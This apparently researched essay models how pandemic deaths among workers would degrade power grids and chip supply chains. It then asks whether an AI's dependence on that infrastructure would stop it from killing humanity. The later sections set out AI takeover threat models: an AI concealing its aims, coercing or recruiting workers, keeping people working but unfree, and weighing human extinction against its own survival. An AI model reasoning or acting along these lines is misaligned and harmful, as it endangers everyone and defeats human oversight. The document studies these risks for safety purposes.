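| 40% | 14% | 36% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

Falling demand helps a lot at first. With half the workers dead, output falls to 29% of its former level, but each survivor still gets 57% as much as before. Output falls steadily, by about 1.4 percentage points for each 1% of the workforce lost, and reaches zero while nearly a third of the workers are still alive. Falling demand can't help at that point because the fixed jobs occupy everyone left.

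The 30% is an invented figure, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for a national grid. Some planners assume that fixed labor matters. Mulhall and colleagues expect the workforce needed for distribution to shrink proportionally less than the load, so they set aside up to a fifth of US postal workers for respirator deliveries that would make up about 5% of daily packages.

### Closing sites to save the rest

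Survivors could reduce fixed labor by closing some sites and pooling their staff. For example, a country might have ten regions with 100 workers each, 30 of whom are fixed labor. If half the workers die and the survivors stay where they are, each region has 50 workers and produces 29% of its normal output. If the survivors move to five of the regions, each of those has a full crew and the country produces 50% of its normal output. Even with 90% dead, the remaining 100 workers could run one region at full output.

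Consolidating regions restores proportional decline only if all the fixed labor belongs to particular regions. A country may need one factory for a rare part whether it runs ten regions or one. If a tenth of the workforce does such jobs, even perfect consolidation can only lower fixed labor from 30% to 10%. Chipmaking probably has a large share of this work, because its toolmakers and chemical suppliers serve fabs all over the world.

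| Workers dead | Output if fixed labor is 30% | If it is 10% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% | 49% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Consolidation hardly matters when a tenth of the workers have died. When nine-tenths have died, it can decide whether anything runs at all.

Merging regions also takes time, which an epidemic might not allow. In the earlier example that counted absences as well as deaths, a disease that killed half the workforce left only 27% at work during the peak. That is below the 30% each region needs, so all ten would stop before anyone could merge them. The survivors would then have to restart the system, which may take more people than keeping it running. If the disease killed a tenth of the workforce instead, 49% would be at work, enough to keep every region running at about 27% of normal output until people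 recovered.

Somebody would also have to choose which regions to save and tell everyone else that their power was being shut off permanently. Workers and their families moving to the chosen regions would need fuel for the journey, and food and housing when they arrived. Some regions might refuse to admit them for fear of infection. Mulhall and colleagues expect neighboring regions and countries to be too busy protecting their own people to send much help.

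The chosen region must also be in working order. Large transformers are often custom-made, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, so a spare from a closed region might not fit. The closed regions also need some workers to cool reactors and guard chemical tanks. If each of the nine kept five people for this, the last region would have 55 workers instead of 100, and its output would fall to 36% of normal.

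Consolidation is therefore most plausible when deaths come slowly, or when one region escapes the worst of the disease and can take in workers from the others. It is much less plausible when every region loses most of its staff in the same month.

### When failing services make more people ill

The formula takes the number of workers as given, but failing services can reduce it further. Gandzha, Kliushnichenko and Lukyanets (2020), in *The Epidemic-Driven Collapse in a System with Limited Economic Resource*, built a simple model of this feedback. Healthy people work and produce a common resource, which pays for the care and food that help sick people recover. The recovery rate is

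$$\gamma = \gamma_0 e^{-E/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the resource, $E$ is the cost of care and basic subsistence, and $\gamma_0$ is the recovery rate when the resource is unlimited. As the resource runs down, people stay ill for longer. Fewer of them work, so the resource shrinks again.

Let $C$ be the cost $E$ divided by the resource of a fully healthy society, and $R_0$ the average number of people each sick person infects when everyone else is healthy and care is unlimited. If the epidemic settles down, the share of people who are healthy, $s$, satisfies

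$$s \ln(R_0 s) = -C$$

This equation has no solution if $C$ is greater than $1/(eR_0)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Above that critical point, the system collapses whatever state it starts in.

With an $R_0$ of 1.25, the critical value of $C$ is about 0.294. The epidemic can settle with 69% of people healthy if $C$ is 0.1, 56% if it is 0.2, and 35% if it is 0.29, but at 0.3 nobody is healthy. The system can also collapse below the critical value if it starts with too many sick people or too little in reserve. Just above the critical value, the numbers can look stable for a long time before they fall.

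A second version of the model adds fixed spending on infrastructure. The ratio of its steady resource level to the healthy level follows the same formula as with fixed labor. Surprisingly, fixed spending makes the collapse less severe, because Gandzha and colleagues let the resource go negative and treat the shortfall as debt or outside aid. A country can borrow money this way, but in a worldwide pandemic it could not borrow engineers, because no other country would have any to spare.

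The model, published as *A toy model for the epidemic-driven collapse in a system with limited economic resource* (2021), leaves out death. People who recover can catch the disease again at once, everyone is equally productive, and there is a single common resource. The model shows that illness alone can produce a failure threshold, even if no site needs a minimum crew, but its critical values do not indicate where a real threshold would lie.

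*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a more concrete scenario, in which illness, fear, quarantine and death keep utility workers away from their jobs. Over several weeks, storms damage the grid faster than the remaining crews can repair it, and small blackouts follow. Supply and demand then become unbalanced, power stations shut down automatically, and too few people are available to restart them.

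A large blackout stops phones, water pumps and the extraction of oil and gas. Without fuel and communications, repair parts can't reach the grid. People in cities run short of food and water and begin to leave, and society breaks up into smaller and smaller groups. Some of these failures would follow within a day, others after months.

Most of the steps in this sequence have happened somewhere. A shortage of workers hampered repairs in India after Cyclone Amphan, Texas lost gas and power together, and Venezuela struggled to restart its grid. No pandemic has produced the whole sequence. Denkenberger and colleagues call it hypothetical and don't say how many workers would have to be missing for one step to lead to the next.

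They also know of no numerical estimate of the chance that a pandemic would halt industry. Their two models put the yearly chance of a near-total loss of global industry at 0.3% and 0.09% on average, but these figures also cover solar storms, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and they rest largely on judgment.

Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that governments could send soldiers to fill vacant jobs. This would work better for driving fuel trucks than for running a control room. They add that if the disease were deadly enough, people might reasonably abandon crowded industrial work to save their lives. Parts of the system could then stop even though enough workers were alive to run them.

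### A tenth dead

At around 10% mortality, the main danger is the peak of the epidemic, when deaths and temporary absences coincide and small teams run short of people. EPRI reports that power plants had used the loss of 20% of a single technical team as one trigger for isolating their staff. If a tenth of such a team died, the plant would reach that threshold when one in nine of the survivors stayed home.

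Some work is also hard to do with a reduced or frightened staff. Mulhall and colleagues note that nuclear plants need refueling every 18–24 months, which brings hundreds of specialists into close quarters. Managers could postpone refueling for a while by running a reactor at lower power.

COVID-19 was too mild to show the effects of mortality at this level, and Western Samoa in 1918 had almost no electrical infrastructure to study. War provides better evidence. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, and its industry kept running. In 1941 it consolidated industry on an enormous scale by moving more than 1,500 factories east, out of reach of the German army.

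Those deaths came over four years, though, and many of the dead were soldiers or lived in occupied territory. The government could order people to move and to work, and new workers, many of them women, filled the empty jobs. A pandemic could kill the same share in a few months and make crowded trains and factories dangerous. Still, the Soviet case strongly suggests that an industrial country can lose a tenth of its people without collapsing. Regional blackouts at the pandemic's peak, followed by a long and expensive recovery, seem more likely than collapse.

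Direct evidence about industrial societies extends little further than this. The claims below about heavier losses are inferences from arithmetic, small communities and societies without power grids.

### Half dead

With half the workers dead, fixed labor takes up much of the remaining workforce, and a control room like the one in the earlier example would have enough operators on only about three days in four. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that supplying the US population with food, water and other basics for three months would take between 14 and 45 million of the country's 55 million essential workers. If half of those workers died, the remaining 27.5 million would be about twice the low estimate but far short of the high one, so the outcome is uncertain. The smaller population would also need less, though its needs would probably fall by less than half.

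In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considers a pandemic that kills half of humanity but damages no infrastructure. She expects at least some regions to keep their power, water and other critical systems running. She argues that the four billion survivors would have plenty of knowledge and ingenuity, and that some regions would suffer less than others. Most of the experts she spoke to thought it exceedingly unlikely that all critical systems would fail worldwide.

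Others are more pessimistic. Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilization, and several systemic risk researchers at Princeton think collapse is likely at 50% mortality or even less. One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40% of people are dead or not working. She could not find a written source for this figure, so it deserves very little weight.

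The pessimists' arguments are stronger than their numerical estimates. Companies and public services save money by sharing reserves, but those reserves can't meet everyone's needs at once. They also divide production among specialized sites, so the loss of one can stop the rest. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which people ran imaginary power companies that each supplied ten cities. When participants could move surplus power between cities, their companies were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten at once.

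Her optimistic forecast is also narrower than it may seem, because she counts civilization as collapsed only if nearly all the world's critical systems produce little or nothing for more than six months. If a tenth of the world's countries kept their power and the rest lost it, civilization would not have collapsed by this definition, even though most survivors would have no electricity. She also doesn't model staffing, so her forecast rests on a general belief in human adaptability, which has some historical support.

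### The Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351, plague killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and most institutions continued. In 1349, while people were still dying, the English government ordered workers to accept their old wages. Parliament strengthened the rule two years later, and courts enforced it. England and France soon resumed their war.

Where too few qualified people were left, authorities lowered their standards. In January 1349 the bishop of Bath and Wells, who was short of priests, told the dying they could confess to a layperson, even to a woman. Regulators might similarly waive minimum staffing rules for a control room.

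Farming adjusted as the argument from falling demand predicts. With fewer people to feed, survivors gave up some of the poorer land and turned some fields into pasture, which needs less labor. Ambitious projects did worse. Siena stopped work on a vast extension to its cathedral in 1348 and never finished it, though the new part also had structural faults.

Medieval Europe's survival is evidence that a society can lose half its workforce without being destroyed. But most medieval Europeans worked on the land, and a surviving farmer could take over a dead neighbor's field with the same skills and tools. One village could harvest its grain whether or not the next village did. If fixed labor was only 2% of the workforce, the formula predicts that half the workers would produce 49% of the former output, so output would fall almost in proportion to the workforce.

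The Black Death is good evidence about an economy with little specialization, but not about a power grid. If a turbine mechanic dies, a neighbor cannot take over the job, and a surviving mechanic's work is useless if nobody delivers the fuel. The plague also took about four years to cross Europe, while a modern disease could reach every continent within weeks.

During the medieval plague, survivors kept courts, taxes and work going even where half the population died, though many people fled and some priests deserted their parishes. Consolidation depends on this kind of cooperation, so the plague makes it more believable that people would do their part, but it doesn't show whether consolidation would work technically.

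### Nine in ten dead

At 90% mortality, almost every mechanism damages the infrastructure at once. Fewer workers survive than the fixed jobs require, unless closing sites eliminates nearly all of those jobs. In the earlier skill arithmetic, about an eighth of skills held by 20 people each are lost. If survivors stayed where they were, few sites could find a crew, and the coupled networks would be far past the point of collapse. One region might still run if it had lost far fewer people than the others or could quickly gather survivors from them.

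Influenza killed about three-quarters of the residents of Okak. The survivors moved to other mission settlements, and Okak closed the following year. Moving worked because those settlements were still functioning and their residents knew how to live in the same conditions. The case is very small and involved no machinery, but it illustrates how people can survive the end of the system that supported them.

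Rodriguez thinks humanity would very probably survive even if 90% of people died in a nuclear war that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate. A pandemic would not damage buildings or the climate, so its survivors should have better prospects. Much of her confidence comes from what she calls the "grace period", when survivors can live on leftover food, fuel, medicine and other supplies while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. She roughly estimates that these would last billions of people several months to a year, and might last a much smaller population a decade or more. She warns that her calculations use poor sources and assume that food doesn't spoil before people eat it.

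The grace period would help industry less than farming. A survivor can learn to grow potatoes from a neighbor or a library book within a few seasons, but training a grid operator takes much longer, and the equipment would decay in the meantime. *Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at the charity research group CEARCH, similarly argues that survivors might have all the information about a hydroelectric plant and still lack the expertise to run it.

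The workforce might not grow back either. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that survivors used to small families would probably keep having them, so the population would stay well below its former level. A world of one billion people could return to eight billion in three generations if every woman had four children who lived to adulthood. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, recovery would take about 2,000 years. An industry that needs billions of customers and suppliers might therefore not recover for a very long time, even in a peaceful and well-fed world.

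### Ninety-nine in a hundred dead, or more

If 99% of people died evenly across the world, about 80 million would survive. The United States would have about 437 power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers left, spread across the country. If a system needed even 1% of its original workforce regardless of how much it produced, it would need every surviving worker. No industrial society has ever had losses close to this scale, so any forecast has to rely on reasoning without evidence.

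Power might fail later in some regions than in others. Rodriguez expects outages within 4–24 hours in some places but thinks a very robust plant such as the Hoover Dam could in theory run for several years without people. Even so, a running plant can't keep the grid working by itself, because people have to clear faults on the lines, and the turbines shut down if their power has nowhere to go.

A few families with a generator and some solar panels could have light and refrigeration long after the last power station had stopped. Rodriguez points out that when 99.99% of people have died, supplies spoil before the survivors can use them up. She thinks abandoned petrol would be usable for about five years and diesel for ten, though her estimate for petrol seems optimistic.

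She considers human extinction fairly unlikely even with only 800,000 survivors, extensive damage to infrastructure and a colder climate. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Denkenberger and colleagues also think that losing industry would probably not kill everyone directly. They argue that older farming methods, with wood ash as fertilizer and more beans and peas, could in principle grow enough food for today's population, although distributing it without industrial transport would be difficult.

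Neither conclusion means that industry would survive. Humanity survives if any one group does, so in reliability terms the groups are in parallel. Industry is closer to a series system because it needs electricity, fuel, steel, chemicals and much else at the same time.

One of Rodriguez's calculations shows how much this matters. Suppose 800,000 survivors form 800 separate groups, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them do is

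$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose industry depends on 800 separate activities, each with a 99% chance of continuing. The chance that all of them continue is the same 1 in 3,000. Humanity almost certainly survives although each group is nearly doomed, and industry almost certainly stops although each activity is nearly safe.

Both calculations assume that the failures are independent. Extinction becomes more likely if one drought could kill many groups, while industry becomes more likely to survive if many of its activities share a region that escapes the disease. But even an untouched region would keep only the activities it already had. New Zealand, with five million people, could run its own power grid for years if it kept the infection out, but it has no industry that could make replacements for the computer chips in its control rooms.

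## What this means for an AI that depends on the infrastructure

An AI runs on chips in a data center that draws power from a grid, so a pandemic that killed the workers in all three industries could eventually stop the AI. Some writers conclude that a rational AI would not kill everyone, at least while it still needs people. Others think this dependence protects people only temporarily or less than it seems to.

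*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the argument in detail. TAI stands for transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change society about as much as industrialization did. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looked at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict.

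Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023) makes a similar case by asking what an AI eats for breakfast. People rarely think about the supply chain behind their own breakfast, and machines would need a comparable one. This argument doesn't support the title's much broader claim, because the dependence may end, and an AI could do a great deal of harm before it does.

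### Three premises

The AI Impacts argument has three premises:

1. AI systems need electricity and, from time to time, new chips.
2. People supply both, and AI cannot yet do it without them.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to pursue them.

It follows that an AI with long-term goals would avoid killing everyone until it could replace their work.

AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. An unattended data center would probably decline sooner, since half its machines might fail within one to three years even with power and cooling. In most places the power would fail before the machines did, so losing grid operators would hurt an AI long before losing chipmakers would.

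The second premise is also true today, but it describes the present state of technology, which is changing.

The third premise is the weakest, because it concerns what an AI wants and believes. Suppose an AI gives a value of $V$ to a future in which people are gone and it keeps running, $U$ to a future in which people live, and zero to one in which it stops. If it thinks it has a chance $q$ of keeping itself running alone, it prefers people to live as long as

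$$U > qV$$

If $U$ is 80% of $V$, the AI would have to be more than 80% sure of surviving alone before it preferred a world without people. But if it expects people to shut it down soon, $U$ might be only 5% of $V$, and a 6% chance of surviving alone would be enough. Dependence therefore gives an AI a reason for restraint only if it expects to do reasonably well while people are alive.

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might have no long-term goals, in which case the argument fails. It adds that such an AI would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. That is somewhat reassuring, but AI Impacts acknowledges that people sometimes commit murder-suicide, and an AI could be destructive without a long-term plan.

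### Could it learn the work, or get people to do it?

An AI Impacts post argues that an AI might be able to work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but could not be confident of this without trying. Robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still have to learn each trade. An AI that killed everyone before practicing would be risking its future on untested skills.

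An AI could practice running the infrastructure first, but AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than lying about its intentions. That seems too optimistic, because chip companies already want fabs that run without people, and Meta is openly testing robot technicians in its data centers. If companies automate the work for profit, an AI could gain the necessary experience without doing anything suspicious.

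An AI might also persuade or force skilled people to cooperate. AI Impacts argues that the AI would need so many of them, in so many countries, that this would be much harder than winning over a small group. This argument is good while the AI needs that many people, but it gets weaker as automation reduces the number.

One reader of the post objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant could also support itself, or would at least foresee the problem. On this view, the self-defeat argument applies to an AI that is dangerous but not very competent, which isn't the kind Yudkowsky described.

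Another reader thought an advanced AI could probably recover any knowledge people have, provided it could see and handle things at least as well as they do. But the reader still expected that becoming self-sufficient with the least time and resources would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a sufficiently capable AI might need far less than the whole economy. Much of today's industry exists to feed, house and entertain people, and a small number of AI systems would need fewer chips than the world now uses. A commenter on the post similarly complains that it exaggerates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial solutions.

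This objection is right that keeping some AI running is different from keeping today's AI industry running. But it assumes that the AI has outstanding engineering ability and robots that can carry out its instructions. No one knows how little such an AI could manage with, but well-staffed fabs have failed after a few days without power, which is a reason to doubt very low estimates.

### An AI that gets it wrong

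An AI could also destroy the support it depends on by mistake. One reader of the AI Impacts post compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the reader's example, an AI acts like a villain without thinking through the consequences. It does terrible damage, then later needs maintenance and finds that nobody is left to do it.

An AI that learned from the COVID-19 record might wrongly conclude that grids need few of their workers, and people could make the same mistake. The mistake is easier to make because losing a few workers gives little warning of the point at which a grid fails.

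Uncertainty about the threshold should make a cautious AI more cautious, but it would not restrain an overconfident one. The self-defeat argument is therefore reassuring about an AI that plans well and knows its limits, but much less so about one with poor judgment.

### Self-sufficient AI

The argument would no longer apply to *self-sufficient AI*, which Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines in *Self-sufficient AI* as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes chips, power plants and the robots that build and maintain them.

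To meet this standard, the systems would have to repair what breaks, replace what wears out and eventually find new sources of materials and energy. Cotra thinks they would also have to make scientific discoveries well beyond what people know now. She says the AI of early 2026 could not do these things.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be capable of running a power plant through robots, but if the plant had none and still relied on human crews, the AI would be in trouble when the crews died. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to be short. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers would rush to automate their work once they could, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

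In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three successive stages of automation for any industry. *Adequacy* comes when machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. *Parity* comes when removing AI from an industry would slow it more than removing people. *Supremacy* comes when removing people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer.

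Let $Y(H,M)$ be an industry's output with people and AI, $Y(0,M)$ its output without people, and $Y(H,0)$ its output without AI. The three milestones are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Adequacy:} \quad & Y(0,M) > 0 \\
\text{Parity:} \quad & Y(0,M) > Y(H,0) \\
\text{Supremacy:} \quad & Y(0,M) > Y(H,M)
\end{aligned}
$$

The table gives invented figures for one industry, with output set at 100 when people and AI work together.

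| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Just past adequacy | 1 | 50 |
| Just past parity | 31 | 30 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 5 |

Adequacy means that some output would continue even with no workers left, though output could still fall steeply as the workforce shrinks.

Adequacy is not enough for self-sufficiency. Suppose the world has a million AI chips and a fifth of them fail permanently each year, so keeping the number steady takes 200,000 replacements a year. An industry that could make only 10,000 a year without people would have passed the adequacy milestone, but the number of working chips would fall toward 50,000. The AI population would shrink by 95%, and it would stabilize there only if the power plants and robots also survived.

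Cotra applies the milestones to two activities, AI research and AI production. Production covers chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment, power plants and everything else AI needs to run. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might have reached it, though she expected teams of AI agents working alone to get stuck within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year.

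AI production would follow. Cotra thinks the resulting AI could learn physical skills from much less data than current systems need. Progress would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. But after earthquakes and freezes stopped fabs, recovery took weeks or months even though experts knew what to do, so installing the AI and building its machines could be slower than the research.

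### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In a discussion with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His median estimate was 50 years.

Lee's main reason is his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The robot company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also says that self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to fix the remaining errors.

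Lee also thinks robot bodies are far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely and heals. A person can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Once someone builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable ones.

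Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls the robots. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful even without better hands. She also expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at once, the way language models learned to write, program and answer questions from one broad body of training data.

Lee expects companies to keep combining specialized machines with people. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95–99% of a job while a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. This would raise output without removing the last workers. The forecast is plausible because companies want to produce cheaply and have no particular reason to replace the last 1% of human labor if it is inexpensive.

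### Robots in late 2026

Robots have improved quickly since that discussion, largely because general-purpose AI models turned out to be good at controlling them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper, whereas earlier language models mostly gave general instructions to a separate robotics model. But Astra often needed seconds to compute its next movement, which is too slow for most robot work.

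Two months later, the robotics company XDOF tested a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a two-armed robot with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. Its success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to a Chinese report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in the test before.

Google DeepMind announced a specialized robotics model in the same month (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The model's success rate at closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, but it swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, according to 智东西 (*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

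Humanoid robots using Google's models also sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose how many trials it ran.

How useful a 96% success rate is depends on what happens after a failure. If the robot had an independent 96% chance of completing each of 20 actions in a row, and one mistake ruined the job, only 44% of jobs would succeed. If it could safely retry each failed action once, about 97% would. Dropping a bracket is usually harmless, but a mistake in a high-voltage substation might destroy the equipment needed for a second try.

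Language models' ability to control humanoid robots is still uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. They practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, including all ten at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

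Robots' rate of improvement is more striking than their current ability. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five robot benchmarks. It reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the following three months. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

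The robots' success rate more than doubled on the same XDOF tasks, so software must have been holding them back. This favors Cotra on that point, but Lee's other doubts remain because the tests don't measure whether robots can work for years, how much repair they need or how cheaply companies can build them.

The number of robots matters too. Cotra believed that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about ten million after ten years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines factory construction and the supply of parts because robots, unlike software, have to be manufactured one by one. Specialized machines could do much of the work instead, but somebody would have to build those too.

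A robot that relied on a distant data center could not repair the power failure that had shut the data center down. Williams cites Princeton doctoral student Zeyu Shen's view that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably need a smaller model to use when its internet connection fails.

### RAND's fourth requirement

RAND, a US research organization, also concluded that an AI would have to keep operating without human support to cause extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes how its researchers looked for a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and found that killing everyone would be immensely difficult but could not rule it out.

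In their analysis, an AI would need all four of the following:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to continue without people to support it

The fourth requirement is that the AI survive "without human maintainers", in the report's words as quoted by The Sociable. Extinction would take long enough that society would begin to collapse well before the last people died, and the AI would have to remain active throughout. In Scientific American, Vermeer stresses that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, though he thinks someone could unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

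The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on AI risk, replied that RAND had asked too narrow a question. It said a far more intelligent AI need not limit itself to three methods that people had thought of. It also argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, which the group calculated as about 0.01% of the population.

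The example is imperfect, because a German army had already invaded, but the general point is sound. The group argues that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. It could also hire people for work it couldn't do itself.

This reply keeps RAND's fourth requirement but changes when the AI would have to meet it. An AI in control could keep people working until it no longer needed them, so its dependence would give it a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them free. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

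### How much harm dependence prevents

The protection also depends on how many people would die. Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Suppose it needs 30 million of the world's eight billion people, and a disease kills these workers at the same rate as everyone else.

| Share of people dead | AI supply-chain workers left | New workers needed per survivor | All survivors |
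|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 million | 0.1 | 7.2 billion |
| 50% | 15 million | 1 | 4 billion |
| 90% | 3 million | 9 | 800 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 99 | 80 million |

Even at 99% mortality, more than enough people would survive to fill 30 million jobs. But each surviving worker would have to train 99 others, across a supply chain that covers much of the world, while the equipment decayed and most of the trainees looked for food.

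Near-total mortality would therefore remove the support that, by every current account, AI needs. Byrnes's objection does not change this for the AI of late 2026, because it assumes capable robots and the best models still can't reliably load a dishwasher. If AI had self-sufficient infrastructure, the protection that comes from its dependence on people would disappear altogether.

If a pandemic killed half the workers, the grid might collapse, or it might keep running at reduced output. Data centers use a small share of all electricity, so a weakened grid could still supply them if the people in charge gave them priority. An AI concerned only with its own survival would have a reason to avoid losing so many workers that the infrastructure failed, but not necessarily to avoid smaller losses. For example, if the infrastructure could keep running after 40% of its workers died, the AI's dependence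 on it would not be enough to protect that 40%.

Gradual decline would give an AI somewhat more reason to avoid even small losses of workers, because each death among them would reduce its output. The lost output could still be small compared with what the AI hoped to gain. An AI that directly needed 30 million people would have no comparable reason to protect the other 99.6% of humanity.

That percentage understates how many people the infrastructure needs. The 30 million need food, medical care, transport and police, and many would stop working if their families were dying. Counting everyone who supports them would raise the figure a lot, perhaps several times over. But that count would probably still leave out billions of people, so an AI's dependence on people is weak protection against a catastrophe that stops well short of killing everyone.

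### Measuring the dependence

Nobody has worked out how many people AI needs. Cotra wants a detailed map of the machines, power plants and workers that sustain the present AI population. She asks how many people could die today without affecting that population, and would track the number over time.

She thinks it matters greatly whether an AI would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, the AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group, which would greatly weaken AI Impacts' reply that it could not win over everyone it needed. Tracking the number would also help settle her disagreement with Lee, who expects the last few percent of the work to keep a great many people employed. If the number stayed in the tens of millions while robots improved, that would support his view.

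A single total would hide important details, however. An industry might need 10,000 people to get through a week, a million to get through a year and 30 million to replace its machines. It might also run well with half its workers but stop with 49%. A useful measurement would therefore estimate how long AI could keep running at several levels of workforce loss. Researchers could publish these estimates and withhold the underlying map, which would show where the infrastructure is most vulnerable.
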